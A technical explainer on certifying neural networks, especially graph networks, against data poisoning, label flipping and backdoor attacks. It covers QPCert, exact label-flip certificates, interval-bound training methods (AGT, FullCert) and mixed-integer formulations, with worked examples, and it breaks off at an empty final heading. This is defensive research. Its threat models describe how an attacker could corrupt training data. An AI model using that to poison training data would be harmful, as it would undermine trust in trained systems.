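*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, by Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, certifies individual predictions against attackers who move features within a norm ball. The method, QPCert, works on support vector machines.

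A support vector machine (SVM) applies a fixed transformation Φ to the features and predicts the sign of f(x) = ⟨β, Φ(x)⟩. Training chooses the β that minimises

½‖β‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The constant C sets how much fitting the data matters compared with keeping β small. An equivalent form of the problem has one weight αᵢ for each training point, between 0 and C, and uses the features only through a kernel Q(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, a measure of similarity. With Qᵢⱼ for the kernel between training points i and j, training minimises

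−Σ αᵢ + ½ ΣΣ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ,

and the prediction for a test point t is the sign of Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, xᵢ). Each training point votes for its own label, with more weight if it resembles t.

The link to neural networks is the neural tangent kernel:

Q(x, x′) = E⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters and the average is over random starting values. The inner product measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. For a linear model f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, the gradient is x itself and the kernel is the ordinary inner product ⟨x, x′⟩.

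In a very wide network, the gradients, and therefore the kernel, barely change during training. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is constant, and a network trained with the SVM's loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. Gosch and colleagues extend this known result to graph neural networks. The equivalence requires a linear last layer and a penalty on the size of that layer's weights.

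### Turning two nested problems into one

To certify a test point t, QPCert looks for the permitted attack that pushes the SVM's output furthest towards the opposite sign. Let s be the sign of the clean prediction, +1 or −1. The problem is to

minimise s · Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q̃(t, xᵢ)

over every kernel Q̃ that the attacker could cause and over weights α that solve the training problem for that kernel. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is certified stable. This is a bilevel problem.

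Convexity removes the inner problem, training. Let mᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) be the margin of training point i, which is positive when the SVM classifies the point correctly. The weights α solve the training problem if and only if every training point satisfies one of these conditions:

- αᵢ = 0 and mᵢ ≥ 1: the point lies well on the correct side and has no vote.
- 0 < αᵢ < C and mᵢ = 1: the point lies exactly on the margin.
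- αᵢ = C and mᵢ ≤ 1: the point is on the margin, inside it or misclassified, and has the largest vote allowed.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the training problem. They can replace training without changing the solutions, because the problem is convex and some choice of weights, such as αᵢ = C/2 for all i, lies strictly within all the limits.

The next step turns balls around feature vectors into intervals around kernel entries. In the networks studied, features enter the kernel only through inner products. If the attacker adds γᵢ to xᵢ and γⱼ to xⱼ, their inner product changes by ⟨γᵢ, xⱼ⟩ + ⟨xᵢ, γⱼ⟩ + ⟨γᵢ, γⱼ⟩. For an ℓ∞ radius ε and d features, this is at most

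ε‖xⱼ‖₁ + ε‖xᵢ‖₁ + ε²d

in absolute value. For an ℓ2 radius, the norms become ℓ2 norms and the last term is just ε². With 384 features and ε = 0.1, the last term is 3.84 for ℓ∞ and 0.01 for ℓ2. QPCert carries these limits through the kernel's formula to get a lower and an upper bound on every entry. For a backdoor attack, it also widens the intervals for the test point.

Two things keep the problem from being a linear program, which solvers handle well. The first is the product αⱼQ̃ᵢⱼ of two unknowns. QPCert replaces it with a new variable that can take any value between αⱼ times the lower bound on Q̃ᵢⱼ and αⱼ times the upper bound. The second is the choice among the three conditions above, which QPCert encodes with two binary variables per training point. A large constant lets each binary variable switch a constraint on or off. If the constant were too small, it would exclude real attacks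 and make the certificate unsound, so Gosch and colleagues derive safe values from the kernel bounds.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, whose constraints are linear and some of whose variables must be whole numbers. For m labelled points it has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, 2m of them binary. With 20 labelled points, that is 541 variables, 40 of them binary. Mixed-integer linear programs can also encode the steps of gradient descent directly.

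QPCert is sound, but it is incomplete because it treats kernel entries as independent when they are not. Suppose the only training point is x = 1, with label +1, the kernel is Q(x, x′) = xx′, and C = 10. The SVM's output at the test point t = 1 is then 1/x. If the attacker can move x between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest possible output is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. QPCert combines the upper bound Q(x, x) ≤ 1.21 with the lower bound Q(t, x) ≥ 0.9 to get a lower bound on the output of 0.9/1.21 ≈ 0.74. No single x produces both values, since Q(x, x) is 1.21 only at x = 1.1 and Q(t, x) is 0.9 only at x = 0.9.

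### Results on graphs

Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. The number of yes-or-no variables in QPCert grows with the number of labelled points, which is often small in graph datasets.

Cora-MLb contains 1,235 research papers from two fields and 2,601 links between the papers. WikiCSb has 4,660 nodes and 72,806 links. Both had ten labelled nodes per class. The experiments also used synthetic graphs of 200 nodes, 80 of them labelled. The attacker could change the features of 1% to 100% of either the labelled or the unlabelled nodes.

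QPCert certified some correct predictions on Cora-MLb and WikiCSb even when every labelled node was open to attack. A certificate against arbitrary changes would certify none here, because an attacker who can rewrite all the labelled data can produce any classifier. In this setting, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignores the links.

The links also helped when only unlabelled nodes were open to attack. This attacker cannot affect an ordinary network, which never sees those nodes during training. Yet with a tenth of the unlabelled nodes in Cora-MLb open to attack, nearly all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the ordinary network at radii up to 0.1, because their better use of the data outweighed their greater exposure. The exposure matters more at larger radii. On the synthetic graphs, extra links raised a graph network's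 certified accuracy at radii below about 0.05 and lowered it above that.

On the synthetic graphs, changing C had little effect on accuracy but could greatly affect robustness. This makes sense, since C caps the weight of each training point.

In these experiments, Gosch and colleagues picked the corruptible nodes at random and gave the certifier the list as input. A result for 10% of nodes therefore covers an attacker confined to that particular tenth, but not one who can choose any tenth. To cover an attacker with that choice, the certifier would have to treat every node as corruptible, and they acknowledge that the bounds may then be too pessimistic.

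Loose bounds also complicate comparisons between architectures. When Gosch and colleagues attacked the models directly, the damage came close to the certified bound at small radii but fell well short of it at larger ones. The simplified graph convolutional network (SGC), which has no non-linear functions between its layers, often had the best certified robustness. But the kernel bounds are tightest for linear networks, so they suspect that part of SGC's lead comes from a tighter certificate rather than a more robust model.

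With more than two classes, QPCert trains one SVM per class and bounds each separately. On the full seven-class Cora-ML dataset, the certified radii were smaller, and certifying a single node took between a minute and ten hours. On the two-class datasets, it typically took between several seconds and a minute.

### The gap between infinite and finite width

All these certificates are for SVMs, which correspond to infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has h units, the output differs from the SVM's by O(ln h/√h), with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. The certificate also holds for the finite network if the lowest output that QPCert finds is larger than this difference.

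The formula alone is not enough to check this condition, because O(·) omits the constant that multiplies ln h/√h. The expression itself is 0.22 for h = 1,000 and 0.014 for h = 1,000,000. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) note in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that the literature does not work out these constants. They derive a faster rate of ln h/h in an appendix, but its constant is also unspecified.

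The probability is over the random starting parameters, so an attacker who knows them could look for a training set on which the approximation fails. Against such an attacker, the bound on the difference would have to hold for all permitted training sets at once.

For a real network, the certificate is evidence of robustness but not a proof with a stated width and failure probability. The guarantee is certain for the SVM itself and needs no assumption about seeds or batches, so someone who needs a proof can deploy the SVM.

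### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Label flipping suits this approach better than moving features does. The kernel depends only on features, so it stays fixed, and in a two-class problem each unknown label ỹ is either −1 or +1. This allows an exact linear description of the product z = αỹ:

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α.

The constraints force z = α when ỹ = 1 and z = −α when ỹ = −1. Sabanayagam and colleagues treat every product in the problem this way, so their certificate is sound and complete for the SVM and the infinitely wide network. It uses three binary variables per labelled point.

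They also certify all test points together, by finding the single set of flips that changes the most predictions. This takes 4.2 hours on average for Cora-MLb and up to three days, compared with seconds to minutes for one test point. When the attacker could flip 20% of the labels in Cora-MLb, certifying test points one at a time certified no predictions as stable for any graph network. Certifying them jointly showed that more than 40% of predictions survive any single attack for all the graph networks they compared on this point except GIN, where 38% do.

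The table shows the average percentage of predictions that stay unchanged under the worst single set of flips. Each dataset had 20 labelled nodes. GCN is a graph convolutional network, and SGC is its simplified linear version. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

| Labels the attacker may flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-MLb, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
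| Cora-MLb, SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| Polblogs, SGC | 95.6 | 89.6 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 1.6 |

After a steep fall, the figures level off at a little over 40% before collapsing. Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause of this plateau open. A few label flips may be enough to make the model assign every node to one class. Nodes already predicted to be in that class would keep their predictions, and in a two-class problem these could be a little under half of all nodes. Changing those predictions too would take many more flips.

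Because the certificate is exact, differences between architectures cannot come from looseness in the bound. SGC ranked above GCN on average on Cora-MLb, Citeseerb (a second citation network) and the synthetic graphs, so its advantage in robustness is real, at least for label flipping. The ordinary network that ignores links was again the least robust on average when the attacker could flip only one or two labels.

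For datasets of this size, exhaustive search is a realistic way to check the solver's answer, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe it as infeasible beyond one or two flips. With 20 labels, there are 1,351 ways to flip at most three and only 1,048,576 labellings in total, so a 20-point SVM can be retrained on each.

On Citeseer, which has six classes and had 20 labelled nodes for each, the models were fragile. A single flip lowered certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7% for GCN and from 65.3% to 35.3% for SGC. A faster, incomplete version of the certificate gave nearly the same results, 10.7% and 34.7%.

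The exact method handles only a few hundred labelled points. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a special case that scales much further. Suppose C is so small that

Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1/C for every training point i.

Since no weight exceeds C, no margin can then exceed 1, whatever the labels. Setting every αᵢ to C therefore always solves the training problem, and the prediction is the sign of Σ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ). The worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −2, they add up to 7. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −5, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

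With this shortcut, Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed exact certificates for CIFAR-10. Some correct predictions remained certified with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data. In an earlier evaluation of a voting ensemble, none remained certified beyond 500 flipped labels.

But the model is very simple. It applies an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer to image features that another network learned without labels. Every training example has the same weight C, so training does almost nothing and there is little left to certify. Mohgaonkar and colleagues accept that such a small C may not give the best clean accuracy, though they describe the accuracy as competitive. A small C also makes the guarantee harder to transfer to a finite network. The SVM's outputs shrink in proportion to C, while the bound on the difference between the two models in Sabanayagam and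 colleagues' appendix grows in proportion to 1/C if everything else is fixed.

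## Following a network's training with interval bounds

For an ordinary neural network, whose loss is not convex, a certifier can follow the training run one step at a time. The simplest way is to keep a lower and an upper bound on every parameter, which together form a box in parameter space. The certifier uses a box that contains all reachable parameters after one step to compute a box that contains them all after the next, and repeats this until training ends.

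Sosnin and colleagues do this in Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), and Lorenz and colleagues developed FullCert in parallel.

### Arithmetic with intervals

An interval [a, b] stands for an unknown number between a and b. Calculations with intervals follow a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.
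- For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, apply the function to both ends.

The rules are sound, because the resulting interval always contains the true value, but they treat every quantity as independent of the others. If x lies in [0.9, 1.1], then x − x is zero, yet the subtraction rule gives [−0.2, 0.2]. The same parameters and features appear many times in a training run, so this excess width accumulates.

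### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

AGT begins with a box of zero width, because the random seed fixes the starting parameters. For each batch B, it then updates every parameter's limits in four stages:

1. For each example i, bound the parameter's gradient over all parameter values in the box, leaving the example itself unchanged. The limits gᵢᴸ and gᵢᵁ capture the effect of poison in earlier batches.
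2. Bound the gradient again, this time also letting the features move by up to ε and the label by up to ν. The wider limits g̃ᵢᴸ and g̃ᵢᵁ capture earlier poison and poison in this example together.
3. Bound the average gradient. The difference g̃ᵢᵁ − gᵢᵁ is the most that poisoning example i can now add to its upper limit, so AGT adds the n largest differences:
   Δᵁ = (1/|B|) · [Σ gᵢᵁ + sum of the n largest (g̃ᵢᵁ − gᵢᵁ)].
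   The lower limit Δᴸ uses the n most negative values of g̃ᵢᴸ − gᵢᴸ.
4. Move the box: the new lower limit is θᴸ − αΔᵁ and the new upper limit is θᵁ − αΔᴸ.

The limits cross over in the last stage because training moves against the gradient, so the largest gradient pushes the parameter down furthest.

The proof that the final box contains all reachable parameters is by induction. The first box contains the starting point, and each step ensures that the next box still contains all reachable parameters. Sosnin and colleagues write the algorithm for plain stochastic gradient descent but note that it also works for other gradient-based methods, such as those with momentum.

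Stage 3 lets AGT use a limit on the number of poisoned points. Its weakness is that AGT picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter. Suppose that n = 1 and the model has two parameters. Poisoning one example could raise only the first parameter's gradient, by 3, and poisoning another could raise only the second's, also by 3. AGT allows for both increases at once, although the attacker can alter only one example.

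### A small example by hand

As an example, the model f(x) = θx is trained with loss ½(θx − y)², starting value θ = 0 and learning rate 0.5. Each of the two training points has x = 1 and y = 1, and every step uses both. The attacker may move the x of one point by up to 0.1. The gradient for a point is (θx − y)x.

At θ = 0 the gradient is −x for both points. The untouched point's gradient is −1 and the poisoned point's is between −1.1 and −0.9, so the average lies in [−1.05, −0.95]. After one step, θ lies in [0.475, 0.525], and this range is exact.

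In the second step, the untouched point's gradient is θ − 1, which lies in [−0.525, −0.475]. For the poisoned point:

- θx lies in [0.4275, 0.5775].
- θx − 1 lies in [−0.5725, −0.4225].
- (θx − 1)x lies in [−0.630, −0.380].

The average gradient lies in [−0.577, −0.428]. The new box runs from 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.428 = 0.689 to 0.525 + 0.5 × 0.577 = 0.814.

The true range is much narrower. The attacker chooses x once, and two steps of training then give

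θ = ¼(1 + x)(1.75 − 0.25x²),

which runs from 0.735 at x = 0.9 to 0.760 at x = 1.1. The width of the true range has halved from 0.050 to 0.025, while the box has grown to a width of 0.125.

About half of the extra width occurs because x appears twice in the gradient (θx − 1)x, and the interval rules allow x to be 0.9 in one place and 1.1 in the other. At θ = 0.5, for instance, they give the poisoned point's gradient a range of [−0.605, −0.405], but its true range is [−0.500, −0.495].

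The other half occurs because θ appears twice in the update, once as the old value and once inside the gradient. In real training, a low θ gets a strong push upwards and a high θ gets a weaker one, which brings the possible values closer together. The interval rules instead pair the lowest θ with the weakest push and the highest θ with the strongest.

The rules also let the attacker use a different x in each step, but this matters little here. An exact calculation that allows it gives [0.735, 0.763].

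The gap widens quickly as training continues:

| Step | True range of θ | Interval box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.735 to 0.760 | 0.689 to 0.814 |
| 3 | 0.865 to 0.878 | 0.759 to 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.912 to 0.955 | 0.734 to 1.143 |
| 5 | 0.933 to 0.998 | 0.627 to 1.303 |
| 6 | 0.943 to 1.021 | 0.432 to 1.516 |

The true range eventually settles at 0.950 to 1.050, but the box keeps growing by more than half at each step. Mixed-integer programming can remove much of this looseness (Sosnin et al., 2026), but it needs far more computation.

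### Why arbitrary data requires clipping

Without gradient clipping, no finite box can cover arbitrary replacements. In the example above, replacing one point with x = 1,000 and y = 1 gives a gradient of −1,000, and the first step moves θ to about 250.

With clipping to [−κ, κ], an inserted point can add at most κ. The attacker does most to raise the average gradient by removing the n examples with the lowest gradients and inserting n examples with gradient κ. The upper limit is therefore

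Δᵁ = (1/|B|) · [sum of the |B| − n largest gᵢᵁ + nκ],

where the gᵢᵁ now bound clipped gradients. The lower limit uses the |B| − n smallest gᵢᴸ and subtracts nκ.

A smaller clipping threshold κ tightens the certificate but slows learning. Suppose one point in the example is replaced. With κ = 2, the remaining point's gradient is −1 and the inserted point's is between −2 and 2, so θ lies in [−0.25, 0.75] after one step. With κ = 0.5, θ lies in [0, 0.25], but clipping also changes the clean gradients from −1 to −0.5, so clean training reaches 0.25 instead of 0.5.

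Private training methods usually clip the ℓ2 norm of the whole gradient. AGT clips each coordinate separately because that fits a box better.

### Bounding the network's outputs

The first two stages of AGT require bounds on a network's gradient. AGT finds them by bounding the forward pass, which computes the outputs, and then the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

Each layer of a standard network takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies ReLU. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes interval bound propagation for a trained model with fixed weights. The method puts a box around the test input and passes it through each layer in turn. The final box contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first box.

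During poisoned training, the weights are intervals too. If a weight and its input both lie in [0.9, 1.1], their product lies in [0.81, 1.21]. Checking all four products of endpoints is slow for large matrices, so FullCert uses a formula by Siegfried Rump, which needs only ordinary matrix multiplications. It describes each interval by its centre m and its radius r, which is half its width. For a product C = AB,

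m_C = m_A m_B and r_C = (|m_A| + r_A) r_B + r_A |m_B|.

In the example, the formula gives a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.21, so the interval is [0.79, 1.21]. This is slightly too wide but still sound.

AGT can also bound the forward pass with CROWN, a 2018 method for networks with fixed weights. Sosnin and colleagues extended it to interval weights. CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines over the range of inputs it can receive. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, working back from the output, to get bounds on the output that are linear in the network's input.

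Working backwards preserves some cancellations that plain intervals lose. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], two hidden units (without ReLUs, for simplicity) each multiply it by a weight in [0.9, 1.1], and the output is the difference between the two units. Plain intervals put each unit in [−1.1, 1.1] and the output in [−2.2, 2.2]. CROWN first subtracts one weight from the other, which gives [−0.2, 0.2], and then multiplies by x, so the output lies in [−0.2, 0.2].

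CROWN is harder to apply to interval weights than to fixed ones. To find an upper limit on the output, it uses a ReLU's upper line if the ReLU raises the output and its lower line if the ReLU reduces it. With interval weights, the ReLU's effect is also an interval. If that interval includes zero, the sign of the effect is unknown and neither line is sure to give a valid limit. Sosnin and colleagues then use a constant limit for that unit, which is sound but loses the benefit of the line.

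CROWN's limits are not always tighter than those from plain intervals. Suppose two inputs both equal 1, the hidden unit computes their difference, and the output multiplies that difference by an uncertain weight in [−1, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic works forwards, so it computes a difference of 0 and then an output of 0. CROWN works backwards and gives each input a separate coefficient in [−1, 1], so its limits on the output are [−2, 2]. For most of their experiments, Sosnin and colleagues compute both sets of limits and keep the tighter one for each value.

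### Bounding the gradients

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the loss ½(ŷ − y)², this is ŷ − y, where both the prediction ŷ and the label y may be intervals. AGT then applies the chain rule with interval arithmetic, from the last layer to the first. At each ReLU, it multiplies the derivative by 0 if the unit's input is certainly negative, by 1 if it is certainly positive, and by [0, 1] if the sign is unknown. The gradient for a weight is the derivative passed back to its unit multiplied by the weight's input, and both factors are intervals.

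Changes to features widen the bounds in both the forward and backward passes, whereas changes to labels enter only in the backward pass. In regression, label poisoning therefore widens the bounds less than feature poisoning of the same radius. But in classification, flipping a label is a large change. When Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on points in two interleaved half circles, flipping five labels gave bounds about as wide as slightly altering the features of 200 points did.

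Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. Its derivative for class i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The network's outputs zᵢ are called logits. Suppose there are two classes and both logits lie in [0, 1]. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately puts each probability between 0.18 and 1.36, although no probability can exceed 1. Lorenz and colleagues avoid this by using the same value of zᵢ in both, which gives the exact range, 0.27 to 0.73. The later AGT paper uses the same formula.

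Even with this improvement, AGT gives weaker guarantees for problems with many classes than for regression or binary classification. CROWN does not help here because linear bounds on these probabilities can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues got their tightest results by using plain intervals or CROWN for the forward pass and plain intervals for the backward pass.

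### From the final box to a certified prediction

The final box turns a problem about training sets into one about parameters. For any measure J of the attacker's success,

max over D′ in T(D) of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in the box of J(θ).

The inequality holds because the box contains the parameters that result from the best attack. The right-hand side involves one network with uncertain weights, which the forward bounds already handle.

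AGT certifies a prediction by bounding every logit over the final box. If the lower limit for one class exceeds the upper limits for all the others, every reachable model predicts that class. For a backdoor attack, AGT also replaces the test input with a box. In regression, the worst squared error is at the end of the output interval further from the true value.

Comparing the logits' separate limits can fail to certify a prediction even when it is stable. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 1] and the two logits are 2h + 0.5 and 2h. The first is always larger by 0.5, but its lower limit of 0.5 is below the second's upper limit of 2. Bounding the difference between the logits directly avoids this problem, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* defines its bounds in that form.

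The certifier computes the box once, and each new test point needs only a bounded forward pass. QPCert solves a new optimisation problem for every test point. The box can also bound other quantities that depend on the parameters. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses AGT to bound how much the loss can change when someone replaces a few training examples. From this it derives a bound on the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data.

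### FullCert and the point at which the box diverges

FullCert uses the same kind of interval calculation. Since every training point may move, FullCert does not need to find the n worst examples, and the upper limit on the average gradient is (1/|B|) · Σ g̃ᵢᵁ. AGT gives the same result when n equals the batch size. At test time, the input may move too, so FullCert puts a box around it and passes this box through the network together with the box of parameters.

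Lorenz and colleagues also analysed when training with intervals can converge. They first consider a hypothetical certifier that tracks the reachable parameters exactly. Its set of parameters converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted training set. In the small example, this set would settle at 0.950 to 1.050. Any further divergence comes from the interval arithmetic.

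The first difficulty is that the radius of the box never shrinks. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so the update gives

new radius = old radius + α × radius of the gradient.

In ordinary training, a step can correct the errors of earlier steps. In interval training, the box only keeps its width or grows.

The second difficulty begins when the box reaches the optimum. Write Θₜ for the box at step t and Θ* for the optimum, which is itself an interval when the data may change. The squared distance to the optimum changes in one step by

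−2α(Θₜ − Θ*)∇J(Θₜ) + α²(∇J(Θₜ))²,

where J here is the training loss. The second term stays under control if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate falls over time. The first must be negative for training to make progress. For a single parameter value in a convex problem it always is, because the gradient points away from the optimum. For a box, it is certain to be negative only if the box and the optimum do not overlap. Once they do, the box contains values on both sides of the optimum, and the gradient interval includes both signs.

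The small example follows this pattern, although its learning rate is constant. The lower limit on θ rises until the third step, when the box first overlaps the possible optima between 0.950 and 1.050. It then falls at every step, because the interval rules update the lowest θ with the gradient computed at the highest θ.

This argument is a proof sketch for convex problems with full-batch training and a single optimum. It does not prove when a neural network's box will diverge, but it explains why FullCert benefits from pretraining on clean data. A model that starts near its final parameters needs fewer steps, so its box has less time to grow.

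Lorenz and colleagues also conclude that small learning rates should help, because the box then approaches the optimum without overlapping it too early, but their experiments do not clearly support this. On the half circles at ε = 0.01, learning rates from 0.01 to 10 all gave certified accuracies between 71% and 75%, with the highest at a learning rate of 1. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that larger steps help because training then needs fewer of them.

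A simple calculation supports that explanation. For a quadratic loss with curvature 1, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − α and the width of an existing box by 1 + α. Cutting the distance to a tenth takes 22 steps at α = 0.1, which widens the box by a factor of about 8. At α = 0.5 it takes 4 steps, which widens the box by a factor of about 5.

### What makes the box grow in practice

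Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on a dataset of household electricity use with about 2 million records and 11 features. They trained networks for one epoch and tracked upper and lower bounds on the mean squared error on test data. By default, the network had one hidden layer of 50 units, the batch size was 10,000 and the learning rate was 0.02.

Increasing n, ε or ν loosened the bounds, as expected. For the standard network, the bounds were still informative at n = 10,000, when the attacker could alter every record in every batch.

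In a second set of runs, the attacker could move 100 records per batch by up to 0.01, with correct labels. The certified error bounds responded to four settings:

- **Depth:** deeper networks had looser bounds, since the looseness from each layer carries into the next.
- **Width:** networks with more units per layer also had looser bounds.
- **Batch size:** larger batches gave tighter bounds.
- **Learning rate:** a higher rate made the model learn faster and the bounds deteriorate faster.

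The batch-size results do not show that larger batches help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Because n stayed at 100 while the batches ranged from 100 to 10,000 records, the share of each batch that the attacker could alter fell from 100% to 1%. Larger batches also meant fewer steps, at most 205 for batches of 10,000 compared with about 20,000 for batches of 100.

Batch size had almost no effect in FullCert, which always lets the attacker move every point. On the half circles at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy was 72.5% for batches of 50 or 100 and 70.5% for batches of 500 or 1,000. Varying the number of units per layer from 10 to 40 gave certified accuracies between 63% and 79%, with no steady trend. Lorenz and colleagues report one figure for each setting, and results at this radius vary so much between random seeds that most of these differences could be due to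 chance.

The effect of the radius is much clearer. Over ten seeds, average certified accuracy fell from 83.9% at ε = 0.0001 to 82.2% at 0.001 and 36.7% at 0.1. The last figure is worse than always predicting the same class, which would give 50% certified accuracy on balanced data.

Sosnin and colleagues also used the electricity data to compare CROWN with plain intervals, measuring the average width of the final box across all parameters. CROWN gave narrower boxes for deeper networks, but plain intervals could do better for shallow, wide ones.

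All this limits the kind of training AGT can certify. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. This can reduce clean accuracy, and the drop can be large for image classifiers.

### Running time and rounding errors

With plain intervals, AGT should take about four times as long as ordinary training, because an interval matrix product requires at most four ordinary ones. CROWN requires more computation, which grows as m²k³ per example for a network with m layers of k units, compared with mk² for ordinary training.

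Measured times depend heavily on the task. Sosnin and colleagues describe the typical cost as less than twice that of ordinary training, but their own measurements exceed this in two of four cases:

| Task | Ordinary training, seconds per step | AGT, seconds per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
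| Steering a car | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

FullCert took 7.6 seconds to train a small network on the half circles, compared with 0.5 seconds for ordinary training. On handwritten 1s and 7s, an epoch took 2 seconds instead of 0.38. Lorenz and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their software, which is less optimised than standard libraries.

The proofs for both methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. To stay sound, a program must round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Both implementations use PyTorch, which does not support this. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect the effect to be negligible, and they note that earlier certifiers for trained models have the same limitation.

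That expectation is reasonable for predictions certified by a wide margin, but it is not proven. In single precision, the largest rounding error for a number just above 1 is about 0.00000006. FullCert's radius for handwritten digits, 0.0001, is about 1,700 times as large, but its default of 100 epochs on that dataset involves nearly 10,000 training steps. Rounding errors usually cancel partly, but this is not guaranteed. A strict guarantee requires software that rounds outwards. Without it, a certificate is more trustworthy the further apart the logit limits are.

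## Tightening the bounds with mixed-integer programming

Interval arithmetic is loose mainly because it treats each appearance of a quantity as a separate unknown. A certifier can avoid this by writing training as a set of equations and inequalities in which each quantity is a single variable. An optimisation solver then finds the smallest and largest value each parameter can take under these constraints. Some variables are integers, so this is a mixed-integer program, like the one QPCert uses for support vector machines. Here the constraints describe gradient descent itself, so the model can be an ordinary neural network.

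### Writing a training step as constraints

The first constraints describe the attacker. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues give each training point i a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker changes the point and 0 if not:

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ and s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n.

Each feature may move by up to ε if sᵢ = 1 and stays fixed if sᵢ = 0. A similar constraint lets a label change only when sᵢ = 1. If the program covers the whole training run, the same sᵢ applies in every batch and epoch, so n limits the number of poisoned points in the dataset. The interval version of AGT has to allow n newly chosen poisoned points in every batch.

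In the forward pass, a layer computes u = Wz + b from the previous layer's activations z. This constraint is linear for a trained network because W is known. During poisoned training, W and z are both unknown, so the constraint contains products of unknowns. These bilinear constraints make the problem non-convex.

A ReLU, z = max(0, u), needs one binary variable a. Given numbers L < 0 < U such that u always lies between L and U, the constraints are

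u ≤ z ≤ u − L(1 − a) and 0 ≤ z ≤ Ua.

Setting a = 1 forces z = u, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. This is called the big-M encoding because L and U can be any numbers of large enough magnitude. Suitable values come from interval arithmetic.

The choice of loss matters because the program includes the derivative of the loss. With labels of −1 and +1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yŷ) is a ReLU applied to 1 − yŷ, so the ReLU encoding represents it exactly. If h is the binary variable in that encoding, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output ŷ is −yh. The cross-entropy loss contains exponentials and logarithms, which products and binary variables can only approximate. For regression, the squared error is simpler than the hinge loss because its derivative, 2(ŷ − y), is linear.

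The backward pass reuses the variables a, since the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. It adds more bilinear constraints, because the chain rule multiplies derivatives by weights and activations. The parameter update is linear.

### A network with two hidden units

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *BiCert*, show the benefit on a very small network. Its two inputs both equal 1, and the attacker may move each by up to 1, so x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 2. The two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is

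ŷ = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 2], so the output is in [−4, 2]. An output of 2 would require the first ReLU to be 0, which needs both inputs to be 0, and the second to be 2, which needs x₁ = 2. The solver rules this out because it uses the same x₁ for both ReLUs. The output is −2x₂ if x₁ is at least x₂, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise, so the exact range is [−4, 0].

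The extra width can affect training. Suppose the label is 1, the output also has a bias that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is always below 1, so the hinge loss is always positive, its derivative is exactly −1, and the step raises the bias to exactly 0.1. But the interval [−4, 2] includes outputs above 1, where the derivative is 0, so interval arithmetic only bounds the new bias between 0 and 0.1.

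### Exact steps with a box in between

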